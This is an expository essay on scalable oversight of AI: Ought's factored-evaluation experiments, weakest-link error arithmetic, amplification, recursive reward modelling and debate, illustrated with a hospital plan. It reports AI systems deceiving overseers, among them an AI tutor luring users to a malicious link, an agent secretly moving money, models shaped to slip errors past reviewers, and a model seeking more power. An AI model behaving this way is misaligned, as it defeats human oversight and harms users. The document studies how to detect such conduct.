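Ought proposed letting rebuttals include explanations as well as quotations, so that the second expert could say what was missing. It also proposed training judges better and using simpler steps, which would make the trees larger. It had not tried any of these changes when it published the results.

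### Rejected truths and the experiment's flaws

The same setting produced 12 false rejections. In half of them, the evidence was too indirect to fit in a small tree. One review spent a paragraph on the small humiliations that a film's heroine suffers. The paragraph as a whole makes the film sound good, but it contains no explicit praise, and an expert with room for only a few short quotations can't reproduce the effect. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed substantially to eight of the 12. In five, it was unclear whether the root claim was true. The experts' opinions were the standard for marking the judges, so some errors attributed to the judges may have been the experts'.

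Ought published a list of flaws in its experiment. The expert who wrote each claim also wrote its tree, and had instructions to pick claims that a depth-2 tree would support best. These experts were Ought employees who knew the experiment's purpose. Their claims stayed close to the text because small trees can't support long inferences. The results may therefore not apply to claims that take more reasoning. The experts may also have argued less well for false claims than for true ones. If so, the judges' job was easier than it would be against a skilled deceiver.

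The comparison between depths was also uneven, because judges of a depth-2 root claim could see up to 400 characters of subclaims and 200 of rebuttals, whereas depth-1 judges saw 200 of each. Ought had not fixed the settings or the number of judgments per step in advance, and it changed the instructions slightly during the experiment. Many participants judged several steps of the same tree, so Ought asked them whether they had learned anything relevant from other steps and excluded the judgments of those who said yes. It took the wide disagreement as a sign that the task was unclear, and suggested starting with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic.

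### The arithmetic of the weakest link

Ought's trees had about four steps each. In longer arguments and plans, the weakest-link rule causes a problem even if every judge is good. Suppose each judge wrongly rejects a sound step with probability p, and the errors are independent. The probability that a sound plan of n steps fails is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a plan is rejected if any of its steps is rejected, and each judge has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound step, independently of the other judges. A sound plan would then be rejected 19% of the time if it has four steps, 46% if it has twelve and 92% if it has fifty. To keep that rate down to 5%, judges could wrongly reject only about one sound step in 230 for a twelve-step plan, or about one in 1,000 for a fifty-step plan.

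The rule can also make judges look better at catching flaws than they are. Suppose one of the twelve steps is bad and its judge notices this 70% of the time. The plan then fails 83% of the time. The extra 13 percentage points come from cases where that judge misses the bad step and another judge wrongly objects to a sound one. If the director in these cases removes the step that drew the objection and approves the rest, the bad step stays in the plan.

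How much false rejections matter depends on how the verdicts are used. If they take effect automatically, for instance as the reward in training an AI system, rejecting nearly half of all sound plans is a serious fault. If the director only uses them to decide which steps to read carefully, false rejections add little work. At a 5% error rate per step, a plan with twelve sound steps produces an average of 0.6 false alarms, and a plan with fifty produces 2.5. The director can check those in a few minutes before rejecting anything.

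*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) applied a version of the rule to language models' step-by-step answers, with an exception for irrelevant steps. Human annotators first marked whether each step was relevant to the answer, and an irrelevant step did not make the chain incorrect. This exception would be dangerous for a plan, where irrelevance can be a reason to object to a step. The exclusivity clause in the hospital's contract, for example, is objectionable partly because it is irrelevant to waiting times.

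### What extra judges can and cannot repair

The obvious remedy for unreliable judges is to have more of them. If three judges read each step and the majority decides, a sound step fails only when at least two of them are wrong. With independent 5% errors, this happens 0.7% of the time. Five judges bring it down to about 0.1%. A sound plan then fails this often:

| Judges per step | 12-step plan | 50-step plan | Judgments needed |
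|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 92% | 12 or 50 |
| 3 | 8% | 30% | 36 or 150 |
| 5 | 1.4% | 5.6% | 60 or 250 |

If the errors are independent, adding a few judges solves most of the problem. But judges who read the same text often make the same mistake. If ambiguous wording misleads every judge on 2% of sound steps, a sound twelve-step plan will fail the check at least 21% of the time and a fifty-step plan at least 64% of the time, regardless of the number of judges.

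In the school experiment by Gehlbach and colleagues, 55% of the control group, who read both sides, recommended merging. About 88% of those who read only the arguments for merging recommended it, compared with about 23% of those who read only the arguments against. A large panel drawn from either one-sided group would have voted clearly and confidently, but the two panels would have reached opposite conclusions. When people in these groups then read the other side's arguments, they recommended merging about as often as the control group. For this kind of error, giving judges the missing information helps more than adding judges.

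A majority vote is less reliable than a single judge when most judges miss a flaw. If each judge has an 80% chance of overlooking a missing piece of evidence, a majority of five will overlook it 94% of the time. If one objection is enough to fail a step, as it nearly was in Ought's best setting, five independent judges catch the flaw 67% of the time. But if each judge also wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps, this rule fails a sound twelve-step plan 95% of the time. No choice of percentile avoids this trade-off. Ought's low threshold of 23% reduced it, because only a strong doubt counted as an objection.

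Whether the pooled judges would agree depends partly on how small the pieces are. *LongEval* (2023), a study of how people check long summaries for faithfulness, found that judging finer units, such as single clauses, reduced the standard deviation between annotators' scores from 18.5 to 6.8. It also found that scores based on half of the units closely matched scores based on all of them. Judging half of the units is therefore enough to estimate a summary's average faithfulness, but not to apply the weakest-link rule, because someone who reads half of a plan's steps has a 50% chance of never seeing the one bad step.

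Dividing an answer into small steps and training the annotators doesn't guarantee agreement, either. Jacovi and colleagues put 13 annotators through three pilot rounds and had five of them label each step. One task was to judge whether a step followed logically from the earlier ones, assuming the stated facts were true. The other was to check a step's facts against Wikipedia paragraphs. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, was 0.46 for logic and 0.49 for facts. In 18% of the answers, at least one step had no label that three of the five annotators agreed on. The answers had only a handful of steps, so longer ones would presumably contain such a step more often.

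Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, see a similar weakness in plans to have AI systems carry out safety research under human supervision. Most methods of splitting up the supervision assume that one person can judge each piece clearly and correctly. For difficult research, they argue, some pieces will still require judgment calls on which experts disagree, though splitting helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole. They also warn that human reviewers share systematic biases. An AI system whose training rewards human approval will tend to make the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. The 5% error rate in the arithmetic above would then be a poor guide, because judges may make errors at a very different rate on ordinary steps than on steps that training has shaped to get past them.

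### Later experiments with people

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the film-review experiment. Evans (2020) announced the results in a post, *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. The researcher Wei Dai later commented under the post that the results did not seem very conclusive and asked what had happened to the further experiments Ought had planned. Ought had also tried splitting evaluations recursively, but it later moved on to forecasting tools and then to an AI research assistant.

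Two experiments on reading comprehension tested a similar kind of help. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), judges had 90 seconds with a long passage, plus arguments for a right and a wrong answer with supporting snippets of text. The arguments did not make the judges more accurate. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, and judges still did about as well with the arguments as without them. Each judge decided a whole question, so the experiments did not test the weakest-link rule. They do suggest that letting rebuttals include explanations, as Ought proposed, might help less than Ought hoped.

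The closest recent study is *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026). The language model GPT-5-mini split each question into subtasks, nearly nine on average, and answered them. Whenever it was less than 80% confident in an answer, it passed the subtask to a person. It then combined all the answers into one. The researchers tried this on questions the model was unsure about and compared the results with those of people working alone.

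Splitting helped when a question consisted of separate lookups, raising accuracy from 45% to 55% on questions that required several web searches. On graduate-level science questions, it lowered accuracy from 50% to 8%, often because the solver had to consider several technical constraints together. Both sets of questions were small, and the science set had only 12.

The worst results were on detecting deception. The test used three sets of records in which an AI assistant or agent might be acting deceptively, with at most ten records from each. People working alone had judged 57%, 17% and 100% of them correctly. When the model split the task into subtasks, every answer in all three sets was wrong. In one conversation, an AI tutor giving gardening advice was trying to get the user to click a malicious link. The model split this into ten subtasks about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away.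 In another record, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the model produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and payment checks. It was confident in all 14 answers, so it did not require a person to answer any, although people could see and override them. In neither case did the model include a subtask to check whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

This failure happened before any judging began, so better or more judges would not have prevented it. Xu and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, telling the model to write subtasks about the evaluation itself, such as checking whether the assistant's behaviour in a given section fits its stated goal.

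### The contract and the clinic

Ought's results suggest that the method would work fairly well on step 5 of the hospital plan and badly on step 2. This is an inference, because Ought tested claims about texts, not plans.

The judge of step 5 can object without seeing the other eleven steps, because the step's text includes the ten-year term and the exclusivity. Some judges will probably still let it pass, since Ought's judges tended to believe what they read, so the result depends on how the judges' estimates are combined. Suppose five judges put the probability that the step is acceptable at 85%, 80%, 75%, 70% and 15%, the last from someone who has worked in procurement. The average is 65%, which would let the step pass. Using the 1st percentile instead gives about 17%, below Ought's threshold of 23%, so the step fails and the director reads it.

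The judge of step 2 has no information showing that the clinic's queue goes uncounted. The claim about the banned film had the same kind of gap, except that the second expert there had at least read the whole review. Extra judges would read the same step and probably find it just as reasonable.

Research on consumers suggests ways to help judges notice what a step leaves out. People often miss important omissions in product descriptions, which psychologists call omission neglect. *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* (2022) reviews studies in which people noticed more omissions when they knew the product category well, were prompted to look for gaps, or had settled their criteria before reading. The hospital could give step 2 to someone who works at the clinic, since factored evaluation limits how much of the plan a judge sees, not how much the judge knows.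 It could also ask every judge to write down, before reading the step, what a fair measure of waiting time would have to include.

Another option is to make judges say when evidence is missing. Jacovi and colleagues let annotators label a factual claim "unsupported", and did not count such claims as correct. A judge of step 2 could likewise answer that the plan doesn't say whether the clinic's patients remain in the average. But every plan leaves a lot out. If judges gave this answer for one sound step in five and each such answer failed the step, only 7% of sound twelve-step plans would pass. The hospital would do better to ask the proposer for the missing information, and fail the step only if the reply is unsatisfactory.

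## Splitting the evaluation again and again, and its cost in human hours

In Ought's film-review experiment, most of the false claims that judges accepted contained a step too complex for one judge. A judge who meets such a step can split it further into smaller questions, wait for other judges to answer them, and then decide. Those judges can split their questions too. The evaluation then forms a tree, with the director's question at the top and, at the bottom, questions that someone can answer by reading a few lines.

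The top question for the hospital plan is whether to approve it. The first judge might ask whether patients would really wait less, what the plan would cost, who would be worse off, and what the hospital could not undo afterwards. The judge given the last question might ask how hard it would be to change software supplier, and the next judge might ask which departments would depend on the software. Twelve more judges could answer that by checking one step each. Three of them report that rotas, purchasing and patient records move into the software. The judge above combines the reports and answers that changing supplier would disrupt the whole hospital, and the first judge learns what the summary left out. The weakest-link rule could not have revealed this connection, because it only covers whether each step is sound. But the judges found the problem only because the first judge asked what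 the hospital could not undo.

### Amplification

A tree like this needs many judges, and most of them could be copies of an AI model. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to train such a model, called iterated amplification. The method is meant for tasks too large for a person to judge, such as choosing between two designs for a city's public transport whose results would take ten years to appear.

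The method involves a person, H, and a model, X:

1. H receives a question and writes a subquestion that would help to answer it.
2. X answers the subquestion. H reads the answer and asks another, and after a fixed number of subquestions H answers the original question.
3. A second model learns to imitate H's choice of subquestions and the way H combines the answers.
4. The second model and X together answer many more questions, and X learns to predict the answers they reach.

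All four steps run at the same time. At first X answers at random, so H can answer only questions that need no help. X learns to answer those, then H uses X's answers to answer slightly harder questions, and X learns those too.

One of the paper's test tasks shows how this works. Suppose a shuffle σ moves the card in position x to position σ(x), and the question is where a card ends up after 32 shuffles. The rule for splitting the question is

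σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

so H first asks where the card is after 16 shuffles, and then where a card in that position goes after 16 more. Once X can answer questions about 16 shuffles, H and X together can answer questions about 32, and X can learn from the result.

H splits each question once, and X's answers stand in for all the levels below, so nobody works through a whole tree. People spend their time showing how to split questions and combine answers. Across five artificial tasks, training took between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of splitting, whereas learning the same tasks from correct answers took tens of millions of examples. But a short program did the splitting, using rules the researchers already knew to be right. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments do not show whether people can split real tasks.

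They still expected the method to work on real tasks, because people in organisations often achieve more than individuals do. Copies of a model should also be easier to coordinate than people, since they can work one after another and have no careers or rival interests to protect. The group also doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies together do only slightly better than one, X can still learn something from them.

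In the transport example, H would ask how useful and costly each design is, and would also ask for a search for risks, which is the part closest to checking the hospital plan. Christiano and colleagues also discussed questions about a hundred-page design document that no single person reads, such as what the largest risks of building the design are. H would look at small parts of the document as needed and try to ask questions that depend on smaller and smaller parts of it.

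### Recursive reward modelling

In these experiments, X learned to predict the group's answers. The group could instead judge a model's work, and the model could learn to satisfy the group. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) developed this second approach. A reward model learns from people's feedback which outcomes they prefer, and its scores then train an AI agent. This works badly when people can't judge the outcomes, for example because the subject is too technical or the effects come years later.

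In recursive reward modelling, people train an agent on a narrow task they can judge without help. That agent then helps them judge the work of a second, more capable agent, which helps them judge a third. If the final agent writes novels, for instance, earlier agents could summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Most educated people could do any of these jobs, but few could write a good novel.

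This works only if each helper's task is simpler than that of the agent it helps to judge, and if the helpers together cover everything that matters. Leike and colleagues warned that if nobody assesses some aspect of the work, training may push that aspect in any direction, including a harmful one. This could happen with the hospital if the helpers checked waiting times, cost and staffing but not whether the hospital could still change suppliers.

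Leike and colleagues suggested having one agent propose how to divide up the evaluation and another look for what the division leaves out. This is sensible, but the second agent can overlook a missing question just as the first can. They also left open whether small mistakes by early helpers would grow into larger ones or whether the process could correct itself.

### The size of the tree

If every judge asks b questions and the tree continues for d levels below the top, the total number of questions is

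1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ = (bᵈ⁺¹ − 1) / (b − 1)

With four subquestions per question and five levels of subquestions, this comes to 1,365 questions, 1,024 of them at the bottom. A sixth level would raise the total to 5,461. Five levels with three subquestions per question would come to 364.

At ten minutes each, the 1,365 questions would take people about 228 hours to answer, or nearly six weeks of full-time work for one person. Ought advertised $25 an hour for participants in 2019, and at that rate the tree would cost about $5,700. Putting three judges on each question, to guard against careless mistakes, would raise that to about $17,000. A hospital might reasonably pay that before signing a ten-year contract. But training a model may take thousands of verdicts, so amplification leaves the lower levels to X.

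The tree's depth also affects how far errors spread. Suppose each judge makes a mistake of their own on 1% of questions, independently of the others. The chance of a correct answer at the top then depends heavily on whether judges can cope with a wrong answer from below:

| Levels below the top | If a judge needs all four subanswers to be right | If any three of the four are enough |
|---|---|---|
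| 0 | 99% | 99% |
| 1 | 95% | 98.9% |
| 2 | 81% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 43% | 98.9% |
| 5 | about 1 in 900,000 | 98.9% |

So errors can accumulate or be corrected, depending on how much the subquestions overlap. Even if judges get 5% of questions wrong, the five-level tree in the right-hand column gives a correct answer 92% of the time. Judges get this protection by asking questions whose answers would contradict each other if one were wrong.

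The figures are calculated as if mistakes were independent, but even judges of different questions can share an error, such as a mistaken forecast of patient numbers. Bowkis and colleagues note that no current proposal of this kind can properly combine subanswers that are both uncertain and correlated.

### Ought's recursive game

Ought tried recursive evaluation with people in 2019, as a game. The top-level question might be what a reviewer for the music site Pitchfork thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review. Two experts had read all of it. One gave an honest answer and the other a wrong but plausible one, and the judge could ask up to six questions before choosing between them. The experts could not misquote the review or lie about where a quotation appeared in it, but they could mislead the judge in other ways.

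Each question started a new round of the game, in which one expert answered honestly, the other tried to mislead, and a different judge had to pick the honest answer. The judge could ask more questions if necessary. A branch ended when a judge chose without asking any.

One game ran for more than two months without answering its top question. By then it had 42 subquestions, and 22 people had worked on 195 assignments, about four and a half for every question in the tree. Ought called this an extreme example. Participants took turns at times that suited them, so they probably spent much of the two months waiting for each other. Still, a tree reaches 42 subquestions after only two levels if every judge asks all six permitted questions.

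Ought concluded that it had not yet shown factored evaluation to work reliably, even on these reading questions. It had expected participants, as they tried to win, to discover good ways of questioning the experts. They found some, but many suited only the rules of the game or the style of music reviews. Ought decided that a few people with a background in probability and logic would have to work on strategies full-time.

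Several of the early ideas gave the experts more of the work. In one, the judge always asked the experts what procedure to use to choose between their answers, then followed it. In another, the experts stated how likely each answer was to be better and which parts of it might mislead. In a third, the experts had to give a complete argument for each answer at the start, much like the claim trees that Ought later tested on film reviews.

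Even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or accidentally chose the wrong answer, and a single mistake could let the dishonest expert win. Ought therefore planned to give the same subquestion to several people and let them vote. To keep trees small enough to finish, Ought also introduced a version in which the two experts agreed to follow a single branch.

### The cost of splitting the work itself

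Better cost figures exist for factored generation, which Ought studied first. Near the end of 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten participants from OpenAI and similar organisations. In six of them, participants answered reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. Each person usually had 90 seconds to answer a small question or split it further.

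A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way. That is at least six times as long, and the increase in total labour was larger still if several people worked at once. The groups finished only a few of the questions they attempted because the sessions were too short. Ought thought the groups could learn to solve such questions reliably with more time and practice. It also found that the 90-second limit made people frantic, and came to prefer limiting how many characters each person could read and write. The 650-character limit in the later game is one such limit.

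In a separate experiment, volunteer programmers worked in relay on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems. Each person spent ten minutes on a puzzle and then passed their notes and code to someone new. One programmer working alone would have needed an estimated 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The 98 people who signed up spent about 47 hours making 281 attempts on 40 puzzles and solved four of them.

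The relay's results were better than they look. The 47 hours come to only about 70 minutes per puzzle, and 15 of the puzzles had fewer than five attempts. Some participants also could not have solved the puzzles alone. The experiment doesn't show how much efficiency the relay lost, because nobody gave individuals the same puzzles for the same total time.

The longest chain passed through 41 players, who made substantial progress but never fixed a line of code that recorded the first digit of a number wrongly. A newcomer could barely understand in ten minutes what the program was for, let alone check all of it, so each player built on the faulty line. Players did better when someone wrote tests for the finished parts or left a clear next step. The judges of a plan could similarly record which claims they have checked and how. Otherwise, a later judge may treat an unchecked assumption as settled.

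### Summaries of whole books

The largest test of recursive splitting used a language model for most of the work. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise novels. A program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised those summaries in groups of about ten, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. It was trained on example summaries written by people and on their choices of the better of two model attempts.

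The people who did this, whom the paper calls labellers, had not read the books. They judged each summary only against the text it summarised. At the bottom level that text was a passage of the novel, and at higher levels it was the model's own earlier summaries.

This saved a great deal of time because the model wrote most of the summaries and people checked only a sample. Labellers needed over 12 hours on average to read a book and more than an hour to summarise it, over 50 times as long as a single small task took. Reading and summarising one passage took a labeller about six and a half minutes, so without the model, 200 passages would have taken nearly 22 hours, much longer than reading the book and summarising it directly. Training on just the first section of each tree worked about as well as training on whole trees.

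To test the result, labellers read 40 popular books published in 2020 and rated summaries of them from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and more than 15% received a 5, but on average they were much worse than summaries written by people. The model's summaries often read like lists of events.

Ratings for whole books were also clearly lower than ratings for any of the smaller tasks, because mistakes at each level carried over into the next and labellers higher up could not correct them. If an early summary was wrong, an accurate summary of it was wrong too but still earned a good rating.

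Some mistakes came from missing context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand, meaning for a dance. The model had only that passage and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also worried about losing themes, such as growing resentment, that an author builds up through many small details, because each detail is too minor to appear in its chapter's summary. Judges could miss the hospital's growing dependence on its software in the same way if each reported only what seemed important in one step.

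Wu and colleagues described a better arrangement, which they did not use, in which labellers would judge each summary against the original text. The lower summaries would serve only as a guide, and labellers could look up anything that seemed confusing or contradictory. The models of the time could not take in enough text for this, and it would have made the labellers' work harder. Models can now read a whole novel at once, which largely removes the first obstacle. The tree would still be useful for tracing a doubtful statement back to the passage it came from.

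### Whether hard problems can be split

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that the approach was a dead end because people are bad at splitting hard thinking tasks. Wentworth acknowledged that the argument was one-sided. It drew on Ought's relay but relied more on ordinary companies, which have strong financial reasons to divide work well and still struggle to do it. For example, a business owner may know what a contract should achieve but not the law, while the lawyer knows the law but not the business. Wentworth expected an owner who was also an expert in contract law to get a much better contract than these two could write together. The difficulty remains even when everyone has good intentions, because people still have to explain the problem to each other and fit their answers together.

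A commenter who had worked on laser equipment agreed, arguing that a team of ten can design something better than any member could alone, but only because they constantly explain things to each other and end up knowing much of the same material. A hundred people with a tenth of the time each would fail. The best fix for a laser problem might be a different algorithm, which someone who had seen only the laser's specifications would never suggest.

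Wentworth also described a danger specific to very large trees. Even if everyone is honest, someone near the bottom might ignore the question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive, each person above may pass it on, whether or not it is true. In a tree with more people, more of these messages compete, so the ones that survive will be more persuasive.

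Wei Dai, who had earlier questioned Ought's results, thought Wentworth was too confident. In economic models, most of the inefficiency in firms and markets comes from people having different interests. If copies of one AI model share the same interests, experience with companies may be a poor guide to how well they would work together. Wentworth replied that start-ups of about 20 people, whose staff mostly did share a goal, had plenty of coordination problems too. Another commenter described a shared house early in the Covid pandemic, where the housemates trusted each other but still spent hours a week negotiating precautions until they agreed on a price for each unit of infection risk. From the price, they could see how much a precaution mattered to the others. Dai answered that such laborious bargaining might not matter in a tree with unlimited free labour, but remained sceptical of the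 approach for other reasons.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out that finding a good procedure for a million copies of one model takes no more effort than finding one for a single copy, whereas a company has to train every employee. Shah had predicted before the first relay that a hard puzzle would take more than 50 times as long by relay, but was still more hopeful than Wentworth about AI systems.

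The relay is weak evidence for Wentworth's general claim. The players were mostly strangers with little practice, and they were solving puzzles rather than judging solutions. Ought described both of its 2018 experiments as exploratory and did not intend them as strong evidence for or against factored cognition.

The example of the owner and the lawyer is closer to the hospital director's position, but checking a plan is less demanding than writing the best possible contract. A lawyer who knows little about hospitals can still warn the director about ten years of exclusivity. The objection is more serious for the uncounted queue in step 2. Seeing that problem requires knowing both how the hospital compiles its figures and what the director means by shorter waits, and a tree might split that knowledge between different judges.

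### Recursive evaluation since 2020

After Ought turned to other products, it released a software library for writing programs that combine many calls to a language model. Language models can now fill all 1,365 places in the example tree for far less than people would cost. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about whether the answers at the top would be good.

Recent experiments with people have been less ambitious than Ought's game. Xu and colleagues split each question only once. Their method raised accuracy on questions about long texts by 25 percentage points over people working alone, but the model passed only 0.5% of those subtasks to people, so it probably accounts for most of the gain. It passed nearly half of the subtasks to people when the questions required web searches. The participants were members of the public, and experts might have done better on the technical questions.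 A follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), treats it as an open question which tasks can usefully be split and how to keep the purpose of the evaluation in view when splitting them.

Developers have had more success with process reward models, which score each step of a model's reasoning. According to a review, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), most of the evidence for them comes from mathematics and programming, where a single step often has a checkable answer. Open-ended work often lacks such answers, and according to the review it is too early to rank process reward models, debate and recursive reward modelling for AI agents in practical use. The hospital's step 7 is open-ended work, since no one can mark it right or wrong as they could a line of algebra.

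*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) divides the judging among specialists instead of building a tree. For questions beyond any single expert, it uses complementary labels, which mark one answer as wrong without identifying the right one. Suppose a question has five possible answers, and a specialist rules out one of the four wrong ones at random. When a system answers wrongly, its answer will match the excluded one a quarter of the time, so if its answers match on 6% of questions, it must be wrong on about 24%. The hospital could use this method to estimate how often a planning system makes mistakes across many such questions, but not to decide whether to approve a particular plan.

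## Letting opposing experts choose which part is inspected

A debate follows one path from the top of an evaluation tree to the bottom. In the example tree of 1,365 questions, it passes through only six. Two expert debaters choose the path. One defends the answer at the top, and the other tries to win by steering towards the weakest branch. If a capable opponent can't find a bad branch, the judge has some reason to trust the branches that nobody inspected.

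### One path through the argument

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. Two copies of a system each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A person decides which copy gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards only that copy.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two debaters, Alice and Bob, advising a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. This continues until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. Neither mentions Bali's beaches or Alaska's mild summers, because each makes only the strongest reply to the last point. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because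 she has conceded that Bali is better than Alaska.

The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that experiments must establish whether this holds in a given setting. It also depends on the opponent's effort. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments at OpenAI, told the podcast host Daniel Filan that a transcript supports the winning answer only if the other side raised all the relevant criticisms. A careless opponent leaves the parts it didn't challenge untested.

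The judge has an easier task in debate than in amplification. Amplification requires a person to think of useful subquestions, and John Wentworth doubted that people can do this for hard problems. According to a comment on the essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, debate only requires that a good way of splitting the question exists, because the debaters look for it and the judge just checks the pieces. The debaters must be capable enough to find it. The essay itself instead defends debate about proposals by assuming that whenever a proposal or an objection is bad, someone can explain why in terms the judge would accept. It does not treat this assumption as clearly true.

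### The complexity result

Irving and colleagues also proved a theorem about an idealised debate in which a computer program, H, replaces the human judge. The program must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. In the table, q is the question, x is a statement by Alice, y is Bob's reply, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

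| Who speaks | When the answer is yes | Questions this can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | H(q) | P: the judge can work out the answer alone |
| Alice | ∃x H(q, x) | NP: the judge can check a solution that someone else supplies |
| Alice, then Bob | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P: the judge can check Alice's statement with the help of Bob's best reply |
| Both, for many rounds | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

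PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out perfect play in a board game with a limited number of moves. According to the theorem, for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play by both debaters produces the right answer.

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers are below 1,048,576, or 2²⁰. Alice gives a total and a count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob picks that half. They repeat this process on the half he picked. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. This would expose a false total, though the judge does only simple arithmetic and one test.

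The proof assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half is wrong. It also assumes the judge never makes a mistake. No debate judged by a person meets these conditions, and Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results only as analogies.

The experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when competing debaters chose the pixels. However, a pixel has a definite value, so a debater can't be vague about it. Debates in ordinary language turned out to be much harder to judge.

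### Physics puzzles at OpenAI

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates that a team at OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019, with people in every role. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that depend more on understanding than on mathematics. One puzzle asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. One debater argued honestly for the right answer, the other defended a clearly worse one, and a judge who knew less physics had to choose between them.

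The first debates had few rules. Debaters exchanged statements of up to 350 characters, and crowd workers judged the transcripts, usually in a hurry. The team then switched to very capable and motivated judges who could question the debaters. Even these judges, who spent about an hour on a debate, did not reliably find the right answer.

The team then aimed for judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. This target was quicker to check than a statistical comparison with a baseline, and it let the team change the rules each time it understood why a debate had failed. The resulting evidence is mostly examples of failure rather than accuracy rates.

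Dishonest debaters often avoided the weak part of their argument. In one debate about ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice's density varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a different question. Judges lost track of which objections still needed an answer.

The team responded with structured rounds. In each round, both debaters support their position with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters, and then object to each other's claims. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. The rounds continue until neither debater challenges an objection or the debate reaches its maximum depth. The judge decides the last round, which concerns one narrow claim, and whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

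Someone still has to choose which objection to pursue. A judge who doesn't know the subject can only guess, and a dishonest debater would choose something irrelevant. Barnes told Filan about a solution in which the debater who chooses gives up a small part of their score each time. An honest debater can accept this loss several times because their choices lead to a real flaw, which wins them the debate, while a dishonest debater keeps losing points without finding one.

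A dishonest debater could also mislead by dividing the problem in the wrong way and then making only true claims about the parts, which left the honest debater with nothing false to attack. By 2020 the rules let debaters dispute whether the claims supported the answer, by debating which answer was better given everything both sides had said in the round. Both debaters also had to build their own arguments simultaneously, because honest debaters did worse when they could only criticise.

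**Shifting meanings.** Short claims leave little room for definitions, so a dishonest debater can decide later what a word meant. One argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg's displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water need not spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but the displacement doesn't increase. The debater switched to whichever meaning protected the part under attack.

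The remedy is cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of the opponent as it was just after writing the disputed words. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now under attack, so it can't choose whichever meaning avoids the attack. If it answers "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it answers "the ice and the air", the honest debater instead attacks the claim that displacement increases. If several copies disagree, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

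Developers can copy a language model in this way, but for human debaters the team had to devise substitutes, such as asking a partner who has read only the earlier part of the debate. In the idealised setting, cross-examination extends the theorem from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and is probably much larger.

Under these rules the judge assumes that at least one debater is completely honest, so anything both debaters accept counts as true, and a debater whom the judge catches lying should lose. Barnes and colleagues thought cross-examination helped in practice, but they still found failures easily, including long arguments with a flaw that neither debater could locate.

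### Two debates about the hospital plan

In an example Barnes gave Filan, one copy of a model proposes a plan, and another objects that the real reason for the proposal is a consequence the user would dislike, such as more power for the model. If the second copy can back up its objection, the user rejects the plan. The hospital director could arrange a similar debate, with a second AI system as the opponent.

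Suppose the proposer argues for approval with three claims: waits will halve, the cost fits the budget, and the hospital can leave any contract it signs. The opponent objects to the last claim and points to step 5. The proposer challenges the objection, so the next round is only about the software contract. In that round, the proposer argues that the hospital can leave because it may stop using the software at any time, and that a hospital that can leave isn't tied to its supplier.

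The opponent now asks an earlier copy of the proposer whether "leave" includes buying similar software elsewhere. If the copy answers yes, the opponent quotes the exclusivity clause, which bars such purchases for ten years. If it answers no, being able to leave doesn't mean the hospital can switch to another supplier. Either way, the judge can settle the debate by reading a few short claims and one paragraph of step 5, without reading the other eleven steps.

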